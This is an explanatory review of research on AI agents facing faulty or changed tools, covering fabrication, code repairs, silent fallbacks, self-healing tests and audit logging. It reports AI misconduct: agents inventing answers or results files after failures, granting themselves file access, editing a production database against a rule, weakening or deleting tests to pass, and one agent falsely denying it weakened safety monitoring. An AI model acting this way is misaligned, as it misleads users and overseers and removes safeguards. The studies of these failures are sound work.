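In the mechanism called "silent ingestion", the agent accepts bad data when they first arrive, without questioning them or trying again, and builds its answer on them. Fabrication was less common after repeated retries. When a tool kept failing visibly and the agent retried at least three times, 7.0% of runs ended in fabrication and 82.2% in honest failure. With no retries or one, 20.7% ended in fabrication.

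That comparison overstates the effect of retries. A shortened reply does not fail visibly, so all runs with shortened replies fall into the group with few retries, and those runs also have the most fabrication. When the tool denied access, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

A second experiment gives better evidence for the mechanism. Kaynar and colleagues made the same call fail at the same point but varied the reply. The fabrication rate was 35.2% when the call returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty reply, and 16.0% when it returned a plain refusal, so the content of the reply made a difference by itself. For DeepSeek-V4, the rate was 25% with partial data and 0% with a refusal, but for the small Llama-3.1-8B it only dropped from 37% to 33%.

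The kind of fault explains about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%. Kaynar and colleagues argue from this 1.6-fold difference that the kind of fault matters more, but both shares are small. The models also differed considerably. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of faulted runs, Llama-3.1-70B in 18.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0% and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. Claude Haiku found the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% against 67.6%) but fabricated more than three times as often, so a buyer who compares only success rates would miss this difference in risk.

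The highest fabrication rate is the weakest evidence that agents hide errors that strict programs would expose, because a program that adds up the rows it receives would also have reported 32,000 dollars. The seven faults that produced an error message are more relevant. The agents fabricated in 6% to 15% of runs with these faults, hiding errors that would have stopped a strict program. For five of the seven, the agents also found the right answer in 55% to 60% of runs. Ordinary programs can get some of that benefit too, since many retry after a timeout.

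The grading does not separate correct answers that mention the fault from those that don't, so the 45.6% includes an unknown number of unreported workarounds.

Kaynar and colleagues also tested agents that could change a file's permissions, which the main experiment did not allow. DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers after a denial rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, because it could grant itself access. Llama-3.1-8B managed this in only 4.2% of runs. Overriding the denial was a repair in this experiment because the experimenters had created it as a fault. In a company, a file's owner may have denied access on purpose, and an agent that changed the permissions would then be removing a safeguard.

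### Whether reasoning helps

The two experiments seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps agents. Kraishan compared models that reason at length before they act with models from the same family that don't. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often, which suggests that more reasoning makes agents less observant. They also changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but were no better at recovering. Kaynar and colleagues removed the written reasoning that their agents normally produced before each action, and fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. They conclude that reasoning protects against bad data.

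The findings may conflict because the studies made different comparisons. Kraishan told all the agents to work step by step, so the versions without a reasoning mode could still write a sentence or two about a result. Kaynar and colleagues removed even that option. Writing a short comment may help an agent question a result, while deliberating at length beforehand may add no further benefit.

How Kraishan measured noticing could also matter. The judge read what the agent said after the tool's reply, so an agent that spotted the fault but didn't mention it counted as having missed it. A reasoning model may work out the problem privately and then act on it. This would fit with its changing course more often, but would not explain why recovery didn't improve.

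An agent can also notice a fault without admitting failure. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in two ways and then gave it tasks that an unrecoverable error made impossible. After training on examples of successful work, the model ignored the error and gave an unsupported answer. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct results, it often acknowledged that the tool was unavailable but made up an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues suggest that the rewards had taught it that every problem has a solution. When they trained the model on examples of impossible tasks as well as successful work, it declined to answer more than 97% of the time, up from almost never.

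The figures from Kaynar and colleagues point to this second step. Without written reasoning, agents answered correctly about as often (45.5% versus 45.6%), so the additional fabrications replaced honest failures, which fell from 37.1% to about 29%. Written reasoning seems to have helped agents admit that they had no answer more than it helped them find one. Kraishan did not measure such admissions.

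The evidence on reasoning also has weaknesses. Kraishan compared only three pairs of models. The difference was large for Qwen3 (67.5% against 84.0%), smaller and less certain for Claude Haiku 4.5, and possibly due to chance for DeepSeek. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so the harness didn't run them. Nobody has yet run both comparisons on the same models and tasks, so neither result is a good reason to choose or avoid a reasoning model.

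### Warnings in the instructions

Agents may handle a faulty tool better if developers tell them it can be wrong. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave models arithmetic problems and a broken calculator that changed a digit, the size or the sign of the right answer. Models including GPT-4 often copied the wrong result and invented a justification for it, even on problems they could solve unaided. A short disclaimer that the tool could make mistakes helped most of the models, and it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when the model worked step by step.

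When Sun and colleagues asked the models only to accept or reject the calculator's output, written reasoning did not always help. When the models reasoned in writing, most of their errors were rejections of correct results, because they had miscopied the equation while reasoning.

In Kraishan's test, telling agents to check briefly whether each result was as expected had no measurable effect on how often they detected quiet faults, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kraishan tried this instruction only on the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5. Kraishan suggests that checking a single output on request is easier than spotting an anomaly in the middle of a longer task.

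But a more detailed warning did help in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks with simulated tools. A quiet fault makes a tool return a correctly formed but wrong value, such as a negative number of items in stock. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when everything worked and about 6% with a quiet fault. When it was warned that tools might fail and advised how to recover, it completed between 25% and 28% with a quiet fault. The warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 7% to 43% when the fault was temporary.

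Kaynar and colleagues used a different instruction, which told agents to report when data was unavailable and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, and most of the drop came in cases where the tool had returned an error. With shortened data, fabrication did not fall (38% before the instruction, 40% after).

These results suggest that a warning works when the model can recognise the fault. For example, it can redo a sum, or see that a shop can't have minus three kettles. If only half a sales table arrives and nothing indicates that rows are missing, telling the agent to be honest doesn't help, because it believes its answer is correct.

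### How an error reaches the model

Even an explicit error does not always lead to a sensible next step. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested whether an error's position in the conversation affects what the model does. Normally the harness returns the error in a tool message, where a successful result would appear. Woo and colleagues also repeated it in a note in the user's turn, with or without a sentence of guidance. For a temporary failure, they told the model that the same call should work on another try. For a refusal, they told it that retrying would not help and that it should inform the user.

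The tests covered 13 freely downloadable models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The first study used six of them. When a temporary error stayed in the tool message, five of the six repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the note replaced the error, those five almost always took the right step, even without guidance.

The note's placement also mattered. In one version, the failed call was removed from the conversation, and Llama-3.1-8B kept calling the tool after errors it could not fix. An explicit order not to call any tool again stopped it in none of 60 cases. Keeping the failed call and adding the note as a new user turn stopped it in 59 of 60.

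Woo and colleagues built this second version into the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze tasks with explicit errors, success rose by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. On Kraishan's tasks it produced no measurable gain, perhaps because one better decision rarely changes the final state of a long task.

The added note had a more striking effect on honesty, although the test was small. Two Qwen3 models, working as coding agents, had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the note, they reported the refusal in all 12 runs and never wrote a results file. Without it, the smaller model reported the refusal in 67% of runs and wrote a results file in 33%, while the larger model did each in 50%. The models must have invented the contents of those files.

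A company can therefore reduce some fabrication without changing its model, because the harness or the software beneath it controls where an error appears. But that software has to recognise the error and give the right advice. In ToolMaze, the layer gave correct guidance for only 29.8% of explicit errors and wrong guidance for 3.9%. Wrong guidance can do harm if the tool changes something. For example, if a payment goes through but the reply times out, advice to try again could lead to a second payment. The method also cannot help with quiet faults, because they produce no error message.

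### How far the results reach newer models

None of these experiments included the most capable models available at the end of 2026. Kraishan used small or older models, and the newest Anthropic model among them was Claude Haiku 4.5. Kaynar and colleagues also used Claude Haiku 4.5, along with DeepSeek-V4 and two versions of Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024. Chattopadhyay and colleagues relied mainly on a model with 9 billion parameters. When they tried GPT-4o-mini, its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 84.0% after the interface changes.

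Stronger models seem to cope better with changed tools, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in tests by Liu and colleagues. The models tested by Zhu and colleagues included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are much closer to the current frontier, but quiet faults still caused most of their tasks to fail, even with a warning. Dip and colleagues tested three frontier models and found wrong answers in 70.2% of runs with silent faults before they added their safeguard.

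Zhu and colleagues also compared six downloadable models of different sizes. With a tenfold increase in size, success on ordinary tasks rose by about 18 percentage points, but recovery from faults rose by only 5. Six models are too few to establish a reliable trend. Developers could also train models directly to recover from faults, as Lv and colleagues did with refusals.

Better models should catch more of the faults that raise no error but leave some evidence, such as an impossible value or a total that contradicts an earlier reply. Other faults leave no evidence, such as a shortened list that looks just like a complete one. No model could detect these without a count from the service or a second source to compare the reply with.

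## Repairs that run cleanly and give wrong results

When an agent writes or repairs a program, a wrong guess about a changed interface can stay in the code and produce the same wrong result on every run, whereas misreading a reply while helping a customer affects only one answer.

These errors usually start when a new version of a dependency behaves differently from the old one. A dependency is other software that a program relies on, such as a library or a particular version of a programming language. The program stops or prints something odd, and an agent edits it until it runs. Somebody tries the repaired program on a few ordinary inputs, sees the expected results and puts it into use. If the repair is wrong only for inputs that nobody tried, customers get wrong results.

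### An order list after a Python upgrade

Suppose the shop has a program that writes each order's priority to a file. The priorities are an enumeration, a set of named values, with `Priority.LOW` as 1, `Priority.MEDIUM` as 2 and `Priority.HIGH` as 3. For an urgent order, the same line of code writes `Priority.HIGH` under Python 3.9 but `3` under Python 3.12. No call fails, but a second program that looks for `Priority.HIGH` to arrange same-day dispatch finds no urgent orders.

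An agent might repair the first program with this line:

`"Priority.HIGH" if p == 3 else "Priority.LOW"`

A check with one urgent order and one low-priority order produces the same file as before the upgrade, so the repair passes. From then on, the program labels every medium-priority order as low. A correct repair would take the name from the enumeration itself, with `"Priority." + p.name`.

The faulty repair is invented, but *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the change in Python as an example of a change that raises no error. Another example is that Python's `sum()` now adds decimal fractions more accurately. Adding 0.1 ten times used to give 0.9999999999999999 and now gives 1.0, so a new total may not match the one stored in a ledger. Adding 0.5 and 0.25 gives the same result in both versions, so a check that used only such numbers would miss the change.

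### One input from the release note

Chen and colleagues built 73 tasks around 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside a browser) and the database SQLite. Seven tasks were controls that the changes did not affect. In 34 of the others, the old program hit an explicit error, and in 25 it kept running but gave different results. In the last seven, none of the available options was a correct repair, so the right response was to release nothing.

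In the main experiments, each repair filled gaps in a program with code fragments from a fixed menu, so the team could run every possible repair and check it against hidden tests. A repair counted as correct only if it met the task's requirements and reproduced the old program's results on the old version.

On the 52 affected tasks reserved for testing, a check with ordinary inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. The team then added one input per task, based on the release note, the developers' description of what changed. This cut the share to 6.5%, and the check still rejected only 1% of the correct repairs. In 18 of the 52 tasks, the old program passed the ordinary check without any repair.

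The ordinary check was fairly demanding because it tested every stated requirement. In an earlier study with 33 tasks, the same team checked only that the program ran and printed output of the right form, and 80% of the possible wrong repairs passed. An agent that edits a program until the error messages stop has little more protection against wrong repairs than this weaker check provides.

In some tasks, the old program kept running but gave different results, so leaving it alone would also have hidden the change. In others, it stopped with an error that exposed the change, and a wrong repair replaced that error with wrong results that were harder to notice. In this second group, 29.7% of the wrong repairs passed when tested on ordinary inputs, and adding the extra input reduced that to 5.3%.

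These percentages describe the available repairs, and a model might never choose the wrong ones. Four language models therefore picked repairs, in 456 attempts each. With ordinary inputs, Qwen3-8B got 98 wrong repairs past the check, gpt-oss-20b 71, Qwen3.6 49 and GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model from OpenAI, 22. With the extra input, the counts fell to 24, 8, 7 and 7 respectively, though the drop for GPT-5.6-luna could be due to chance.

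### Whole programs written by models

Three of the models then wrote complete programs, as coding agents normally do. Each made 208 attempts without seeing the extra input. The percentages in the two middle columns are averages over the documented changes and cover only wrong programs that ran cleanly on the ordinary input.

| Model | Wrong programs that ran cleanly | Accepted with ordinary inputs | Accepted with the extra input | Wrong programs accepted, as a share of all attempts |
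|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 51.7% | 11.4% | 12.0%, then 2.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 65 | 65.3% | 11.3% | 22.6%, then 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23 | 71.3% | 48.1% | 8.2%, then 5.8% |

GPT-5.6-luna, the commercial model, wrote the fewest wrong programs, but the extra input missed about half of them. With that input in place, it got more wrong programs accepted per attempt than either of the other models. The comparison makes gpt-oss-20b look better than it is, because that model failed to return a usable program in 62 attempts and so could not have a wrong one accepted in those cases. GPT-5.6-luna's 23 wrong programs also came from only nine of the changes. Even so, if a company switches to a better model, the same check may not catch the errors that remain.

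The extra input had no cost in correct repairs here. Every correct program that ran cleanly passed both checks, for all three models.

### Why a model's own tests helped less

Coding agents often write tests for their own work. In the menu experiment, Chen and colleagues had each model write test inputs from the release note before attempting the repair. The number of accepted wrong repairs fell from 98 to 80 for Qwen3-8B, from 71 to 47 for gpt-oss-20b, from 49 to 30 for Qwen3.6, and from 22 to 9 for GPT-5.6-luna. None of these reductions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

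One reason is that the weaker models wrote few usable tests. Qwen3-8B produced valid tests for 30 of the 73 tasks, compared with 71 for GPT-5.6-luna. Its tests also missed 33.0% of its own wrong first attempts, while three inputs from a separate GPT-5.6-luna run missed 17.0%.

The data do not clearly show that a model that misunderstands a release note will write tests that share the misunderstanding. On the 21 tasks for which every model had valid tests, a model's own tests let through 16.1% of its wrong repairs, and other models' tests let through 18.7%. The test writer's skill seems to matter more than whether it also wrote the repair, but the team made this comparison after seeing the results, and it involves few wrong repairs.

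Models were also bad at judging which old results a repair still had to reproduce. In the separate GPT-5.6-luna run, the model wrote 176 valid inputs and marked 35 as cases where the old result no longer applied. Inputs that revealed the change were overrepresented among those 35. The check accepted 7.0% of the wrong repairs on the menu when it used all 176 inputs, up to three per task, and 15.7% when the 35 were excluded.

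In the experiment with whole programs, the models also had to state the result they expected from each test, and they were often wrong. gpt-oss-20b's tests rejected 65% of its own correct programs, Qwen3.6's rejected 49% and GPT-5.6-luna's rejected 13%. An agent that trusted such a test could break a correct repair to make the test pass. Running the old program on the old version gives a more reliable expected result, if someone has kept a working copy.

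### The menu and the hidden tests

The 41.0% figure depends on the menu. When the team enlarged the menu from 405 code fragments to 1,491, only 27.8% of the wrong repairs passed on ordinary inputs, because most of the added fragments failed visibly. But the number that passed rose from 113 to 445. The extra input reduced that number to 14 on the smaller menu and 46 on the larger one, so it helped on both. Neither percentage can be used as an estimate for software in general.

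The team then added wrong fragments that gave the right results on ordinary inputs. Of the 297 wrong repairs this produced in the test tasks, 31 also passed with the extra input. Some contained a limit that was slightly off, and others applied a safeguard too broadly. The extra input tested only one of the affected cases, and these repairs were wrong on others. Only 10 of the 297 passed both the team's input and the inputs from the separate GPT-5.6-luna run.

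The same people wrote the repair options, the extra inputs and the hidden tests that defined a correct result, which could have biased the results. The separate model saw neither the program nor the hidden tests, and its inputs did almost as well as the team's, which partly addresses this concern.

An AI audit objected to the hidden tests for 34 of the 73 tasks, most often because they seemed stricter than the task required. Three people, including the first author, then reviewed the tests for 40 tasks to see whether they were too strict. They upheld none of the audit's 11 objections in that sample, but a majority found one other test too strict. No human reviewed the audit's other criteria, such as whether the tests were complete. Removing the disputed checks changed no verdict, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not meet the standard they had set in advance for strong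 evidence.

The experiment covers public software with detailed release notes, much of it familiar to the models from training. Without release notes, GPT-5.6-luna still chose a correct repair in 37 of 45 Python tasks. The models have no such familiarity with the shop's stock service, and if its owner renames a status without mentioning it, nobody can write the extra input.

### Fallback values and swallowed exceptions

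An agent can also write code that hides future errors. Most programming languages signal an error with an exception, which stops the program unless some code catches it. Programmers say that code "swallows" an exception when it catches the exception and continues without reporting it. A fallback value has a similar effect. If a program shows zero whenever it cannot read the stock level, users cannot tell a broken connection from an empty warehouse.

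Columbia University's DAPLab built more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools and in January 2026 described nine recurring kinds of failure. In one, agents wrote just enough error handling to keep an application running, but it didn't tell the user when something went wrong. A journal app was supposed to summarise each entry with a language model, but the agent had put in a placeholder instead of asking for a real access key. Every call failed, and the user saw the fixed text "Today was a good day…". In another version, the app recorded the error where only developers would look, while the screen kept showing "Generating…".

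The group chose its examples from hundreds of failures and does not say how often this one occurs. It identifies the people most at risk as those who build applications by describing what they want and never read the code. A message on the screen may be their only sign of a fault.

*The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) follows one such fault through several repairs. Meiklejohn was using AI agents to build Zabriskie, an app for live music fans. A background routine was meant to check the time every minute and mark each concert as live when it started. On its first day it marked none, because the server lacked time zone data. The code received empty text instead of a time zone, skipped every concert and recorded no error. Five days later, a mismatch between two data types stopped the routine again, and nobody noticed for two days.

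The routine also skipped any concert with missing details. Of 684 scheduled concerts, 204 had no venue coordinates and 176 had no start time. The repair filled these gaps with New York time and a 7 p.m. start. The next evening, the database held two entries for the same concert, because another AI tool had added a duplicate under a slightly different venue name. The real entry had a start time of 7:30, but the duplicate had none, so the routine gave the duplicate the fallback time and marked it as live before the real entry. Fans who had signed up for the real entry received no notification.

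Skipping incomplete entries hid the missing data, and the fallback then made a faulty entry look valid. A strict routine would have reported the concert with no start time, and somebody could have found the duplicate before the show.

During one of these failures, an agent also marked a concert as live by editing the production database directly, against a rule it had been given. The edit gave fans their concert page but removed the only case that could have shown whether the repaired code worked. Meiklejohn had the agents log their own mistakes, and 13 of 64 incidents carry the label "silent failure suppression". The incidents come from one developer's project and one set of labels, so the proportion is weak evidence about other software.

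Tests often miss this kind of code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests, or proposed code changes, written by agents. Tests missed error handling most consistently, leaving up to 86.0% of it untested in Java and 81.0% in Python. A passing test suite may therefore show only that the program works when nothing goes wrong.

### Tests that repair themselves

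Some companies now let software repair the tests too. A user-interface test operates a website as a customer would, for example by clicking the "Buy" button and checking that the basket contains one kettle. These tests often break for harmless reasons, such as a new label on the button. When a self-healing test can't find an element, it looks for the most similar one and continues, which saves a lot of tedious maintenance.

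The same tolerance can stop a test from catching faults. If the "Buy" button has disappeared by mistake, the tool may choose "Save for later" as the closest match. *Self-Healing Software Systems* (2025) also describes tools that regenerate a test's expected output. If a fault puts two kettles in the basket and a tool copies that result into the test, the test will then pass only when there are two kettles. Chen and colleagues avoided this by taking the expected results from the old program. *Self-Healing Software Systems* acknowledges that it is still hard to tell an unreliable test from a genuine fault, and that a person often has to decide.

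*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) draws on 300 reports and 636 test runs from a large company's user-interface testing. Agents that repaired tests with little supervision sometimes got a passing result by weakening the condition a test checked or by deleting the test, which left the defect in place but undetected.

A check can also stop working without anyone changing its condition. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a record of silent failures in a working agent system, mentions 67 checks that had been executing empty text and verified nothing. In the same system, a repair for one silent failure caused a worse one. A new helper for retrying commands passed on an error code, and 20 scripts that were set to stop at any error ended halfway through. Stopping did not help because nobody received the error.

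### Whether human programmers do the same

People also swallow exceptions and write careless fallbacks, so the question is whether coding agents do it more. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) compared 955 files attributed to AI with 955 written by people, matched by programming language and size. A scanner with fixed rules found about 42% more exception-handling problems in the AI files than in the human ones (263 against 185). It found nearly the same number of scattered fallback values in both (33 against 35).

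Parris suggests that training favours code that appears to work because human raters penalise a crash more than a wrong result, but the comparison does not test that explanation. The scanner also flags patterns that may be harmless in context, and the two sets of files may come from different kinds of project. The result supports a moderate difference in how the two sets handle exceptions, and people have the same habit.

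In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) found that the rate at which developers reversed accepted changes differed more between agent products than between agents and people. The data cover 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Developers reversed 6.1% of accepted changes by OpenAI's Codex within 90 days, compared with 14.5% for Devin, another agent, and 11.5% for people. These figures are evidence against the idea that agents' code is generally worse. But developers reverse a change only after they notice a problem, so a repair whose wrong results go unnoticed would count as a success.

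Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, ran a more controlled comparison. They filled in a program's missing functions with either the original developers' code or an agent's code. Both versions passed the existing tests. An agent then had to make the same further change to each version. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, it succeeded less often when it started from agent-written code. The largest gap was between a 32.0% success rate with the agent's code and 45.2% with the human code.

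The team looked for an explanation in the cases where only one of the two versions led to success. The odds that this was the human version were 1.83 times as high if the first agent had changed how the code validated input or handled errors. In one typical change, the agent's code returned an empty value where the human code raised an error. But this category also includes added checks that make the code stricter, so the figure does not measure the effect of silent fallbacks alone. The statistical model also accounts for only a small part of the outcomes.

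Patel and colleagues found that the second agent left the altered error handling untouched in 85.9% of the failures they examined. A language model acting as judge linked the failed test to it in 20.6%. In the remaining cases where the altered error handling stayed in the program, the tests gave nobody a reason to look at it.

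## What logs show and how errors build up

Suppose the shop's staff suspect that their assistant gave customers wrong answers about kettles in June. The tests passed, so they turn to the logs, which are records of what the software did. If the assistant were an ordinary program, they could read its code to work out how it would have handled any reply from the stock service. But an agent may handle the same reply differently on different days, so only a record made in June can show what it did then.

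### What an auditor needs

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological record that reveals tampering and links technical events to the people responsible for them. The trail should be useful even with gaps, because no single organisation controls every stage of a model's life. The shop has the same difficulty, because the owner of the stock service knows what changed but only the shop knows what its agent told customers.

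To reconstruct a single workaround, an auditor needs:

1. the tool description and schema that the model read, with their version
2. the exact request that the harness sent
3. the raw reply, before the harness or the model reworded it
4. the version of the service that executed the call, which may not be the one the model read about
5. what the agent changed or assumed, and why
6. who learned of the workaround, and when

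The request and the reply can show that the agent answered wrongly, but not whose error it was. If the schema in June permitted only `in_stock` and `sold_out`, the service violated it by sending `available`, and the agent carried on without reporting the violation. If the schema already listed and explained `available`, the agent misread a valid reply. Today's schema isn't enough to tell which happened, because the owner may have changed it since June.

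### What common logs leave out

Rodrigues and Vas, whose advice on MCP servers draws partly on five servers in commercial use, recommend logging five things for each call: the tool's name, a hash of the input, the response time, the size of the output and any error code. On the day of the rename, the shop's log would show the same tool, the same hash and no error. The only trace of the change would be one extra byte in the output size, because `available` is one character longer than `in_stock`. Such a log helps find slow or broken tools and keeps customers' data out of the files, but nobody could reconstruct a workaround from it.

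*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a much fuller record. Each entry includes the action the model proposed, the command that ran, the result, any human approval, and hashes of the software involved.

| What an auditor needs | Log recommended by Rodrigues and Vas | *Agent Flight Recorder* |
|---|---|---|
| Description and version the model read | Tool name only | Hashes of the tool's wrapper and of retrieved sources |
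| Exact request | A hash | Yes |
| Raw reply | Its size | Yes |
| Version that executed the call | No | Hashes of the agent's own software, but no version for a remote service |
| What the agent changed, and why | No | Proposed and executed actions, without the reasoning |
| Who learned of it | No | Human approvals only |

Rodrigues and Vas separately advise services to state a version number and raise it after a breaking change. A harness could log that number, but this would not have helped in Tian Pan's story of the renamed stock status, because the owner did not consider the rename a breaking change.

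OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many companies use for their logs, has conventions for generative AI. In late 2025 these covered a tool's name, its description and the type of any error. Recording a call's arguments and result was optional, since both can contain personal data. The conventions had no standard field for how an agent interpreted an unfamiliar value, or for whom it told about that interpretation.

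MCP's change notice indicates only that a service's list of tools has changed, so a client has to fetch the new list and compare it with a stored copy of the old one to find out what is different. If the client kept no copy, the log can show only that something changed that day. Copies need not take much space, because the shop could store each description once and put its hash in every log entry where the agent relied on it.

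Other proposals focus on the links between entries. The sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) ties a tool call to the session, the agent's plan and the permission it used, so an investigator could find which calls used a certain permission after the plan changed. That would help find an agent that switched to another route after an error. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) finds that records of agents need ways to show which evidence supports or contradicts a claim and which stored memories are no longer valid. *LEDGER* (2026) builds some of these links by running alongside an unmodified agent and collecting its messages, tool calls and files. A reviewer can start from a conclusion, such as "the kettle is sold out", and follow the links back to the reply it was based on.

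### Whether an agent can keep its own record

Unlike an ordinary client, an agent can add its own explanation to the log. If it wrote "The service returned `available`, which I read as `in_stock`", the shop's staff would see both what changed and what the new word probably means, whereas a crash report contains only the unknown word.

This works only for faults that the agent notices. Suppose the shop's agent wrote notes as often as Kraishan's agents saw a problem (58.8% of the time with a quiet fault, 26.8% with none), and one conversation in 100 involved a quiet fault. In 10,000 conversations, it would write about 59 notes on real faults and 2,653 on replies that were fine. Only about one note in 46 would concern a real fault, and staff would probably stop reading them. Kraishan's agents worked on tasks with several steps, so an agent that only looks up stock may raise fewer false alarms.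 But when faults are rare, even a modest rate of false alarms produces more false notes than useful ones.

The explanation may also be untrue. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, models invented justifications for the broken calculator's results. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied weakening the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported.

*Agent Flight Recorder* deliberately omits the model's reasoning and records an action's observable result, not the agent's interpretation of it. That is the right rule for evidence, but it discards the most convenient clue to a workaround. The shop would do better to keep the agent's explanation in a separate field, next to a raw reply copied by the harness without involving the model. If the agent writes that the service reported no stock and the reply contains `available`, anyone can see the contradiction.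 An explanation that matches the reply could still misstate the agent's reasons, but for repairing the shop's assistant, it matters more to know which word the assistant misread.

### Notices that do not reach the agent

Many interface changes come with a warning. A service can include the warning in a reply by using either of two HTTP headers, which are lines of information sent alongside the reply's content. The `Sunset` header, which RFC 8594 defined in 2019, gives a date after which an address will probably stop responding. The `Deprecation` header, from RFC 9745 in 2025, gives the date from which the owner considers a function outdated. The reply's content need not change, so existing clients keep working in the meantime.

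A client benefits only if it reads the headers. *The Tool Schema Migration That Broke Your Agent's Retries for Two Weeks*, another essay on tianpan.co, argues that an agent's tool wrapper "almost certainly" removes them, because programmers write wrappers to pass on only the answer. The essay gives no count of wrappers, but the reasoning is sound, because a programmer has to decide to forward a header and has little reason to do so while everything works.

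In the essay's illustration, a search service renames the field `snippet` to `excerpt`. The owner gives six weeks' notice, with a banner in the documentation and three reminder emails. Every human customer switches in time, but nobody updates the agent's wrapper. The wrapper raises an error on the first reply without `snippet`. The harness wrongly treats this as a temporary failure and tries three times before it gives up, and the agent then answers without the search tool. The tool doesn't work for fourteen days, while a dashboard shows that retries are within their limit.

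The wrapper in this story is a strict client, and it detected the rename on the first call. But the tolerant software around it treated the error as routine, so no person received it. That was enough to keep the failure silent, even if the agent misread nothing.

The essay recommends that the wrapper pass deprecation headers to the software that manages the agent, which should alert a person when, for example, a tool will close in 30 days and nobody has scheduled an update. It also recommends that a named staff member receive announcements from each tool's owner. The essay would keep the headers out of the text the model reads, which seems sensible because a model answering a customer's question can do nothing about a closure next month.

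### Owners who cannot see their clients

The owner of a service also loses information. To retire an old version safely, the owner needs to know who still uses it, and apidays' *API Retirement and End of Life Strategy* recommends detailed data on traffic and client identity. The owner can then contact the affected customers instead of sending a vague announcement to everyone. When this data is missing, discussions about closing a version stall because nobody can judge the consequences.

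Agents make this harder because their knowledge of an interface can come from several places that an email to registered developers doesn't update. *Deprecating an API When Your Biggest Client Is a Prompt* (Pan, 2026) lists three. The model may remember the interface from its training data, which is often a year or more out of date and favours whatever appeared most often. A developer may have pasted the old documentation into the agent's instructions or tool definitions. Or the agent may search a stored copy of the documentation. If a company refreshes that copy every three months, a six-month notice period covers only two refreshes.

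Pan imagines an API owner who announces the closure of version 1 six months ahead, adds `Sunset` headers to every reply and then switches that version off. Traffic to it grows instead of stopping, because agents retry, reword their requests and guess at other addresses. The owner would at least see the increase easily, but the agents' users might see only slightly worse answers.

Lane (2026), in *The Client Stack Did Not Collapse, It Went Dark*, describes the same loss from the side of the companies that use these services. Developers who connected to an interface used to leave traces, such as a library with a version number, a saved set of requests or a proxy log. A company could search for these traces to find out which services it depended on. In a follow-up a day later, Lane (2026) explains that an agent can read the documentation, write a small client for the three functions it needs,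 and use it, all within one session. When the session ends, the code is gone, and nobody can tell which version of the interface the model based it on.

As a remedy, a reader suggested Hey API, a program that generates client code from an interface's current published contract and can limit that code to selected functions. Lane used it to generate code for three of the five functions that manage access keys at Twilio, a telephone and messaging company. The process produces files that staff can store and compare, and it records which contract they came from. But Lane points out that an agent in the middle of a task will not look for a tool it has no information about, so somebody has to build it into the agent's environment.

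Network companies have begun to offer partial substitutes for the missing records. Lane (2026), in *The Network Learned to See Agent Traffic, and It Learned by Guessing*, reports that Cloudflare can now detect MCP traffic on a company's network, and that the firm Fingerprint has published a guide to identifying which AI tool is calling an MCP server. Rodrigues and Vas advise services to log the caller's identity with every call, which is more reliable than guessing. Even then, an owner who can identify the shop as the caller still can't see how the shop's agent interprets `in_stock`.

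It is also unclear how often interfaces change in ways that matter. Okapi, a product that scans companies' code for calls to outdated interfaces, was tracking 841 dated breaking changes across 1,173 providers in early November 2026, according to Lane. Its makers have a product to promote, and the count includes retired AI models as well as changed functions. The count doesn't measure how often interfaces change without notice. Such a scanner would also miss client code that existed only during an agent's session.

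Agents sometimes make outdated information more visible. API Evangelist (2026), Lane's site, describes an old documentation page that told users to contact support for something they had been able to do with a button for a year. People had overlooked the page, but AI models followed it exactly and sent users to the support team. The extra work gave the company a reason to correct the page. An agent that found the button by itself would have served the user better, but the page would have stayed as it was.

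### How a stored workaround meets the next change

Updates to tools lowered agents' scores in tests by Liu and colleagues, even though every run began with current descriptions. An agent with a memory also carries over information from earlier runs. Both points weaken the argument by Steve Krouse, whom Willison (2025) quotes, that the owner of an MCP server has made no promise to keep it the same and can change it constantly. The argument has some merit, because a model reads the server's description every time, whereas code that a developer has written and left running breaks when an ordinary interface changes.

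Many agents save notes from earlier tasks, and the harness adds these to later conversations. Suppose that in March the shop's agent first sees `available`, correctly takes it to mean in stock, and saves the note "`available` means in stock". Over the next six months it answers thousands of customers using this note. In September the stock service's owner extends `available` to goods that a supplier can deliver within a month, and explains this in the tool's description. An agent without the note might read the description and adapt, but the shop's agent also has a conflicting note that has apparently worked every time.

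Du (2026) calls this hazard schema drift in the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*. When an interface changes, stored notes on how to use it become invalid, and the share of invalid notes grows unless something removes them. Du considers it essential to track versions and validate stored notes, but finds that developers rarely do so. Current systems are also poor at forgetting selectively, so the old note may remain after a corrected one is saved.

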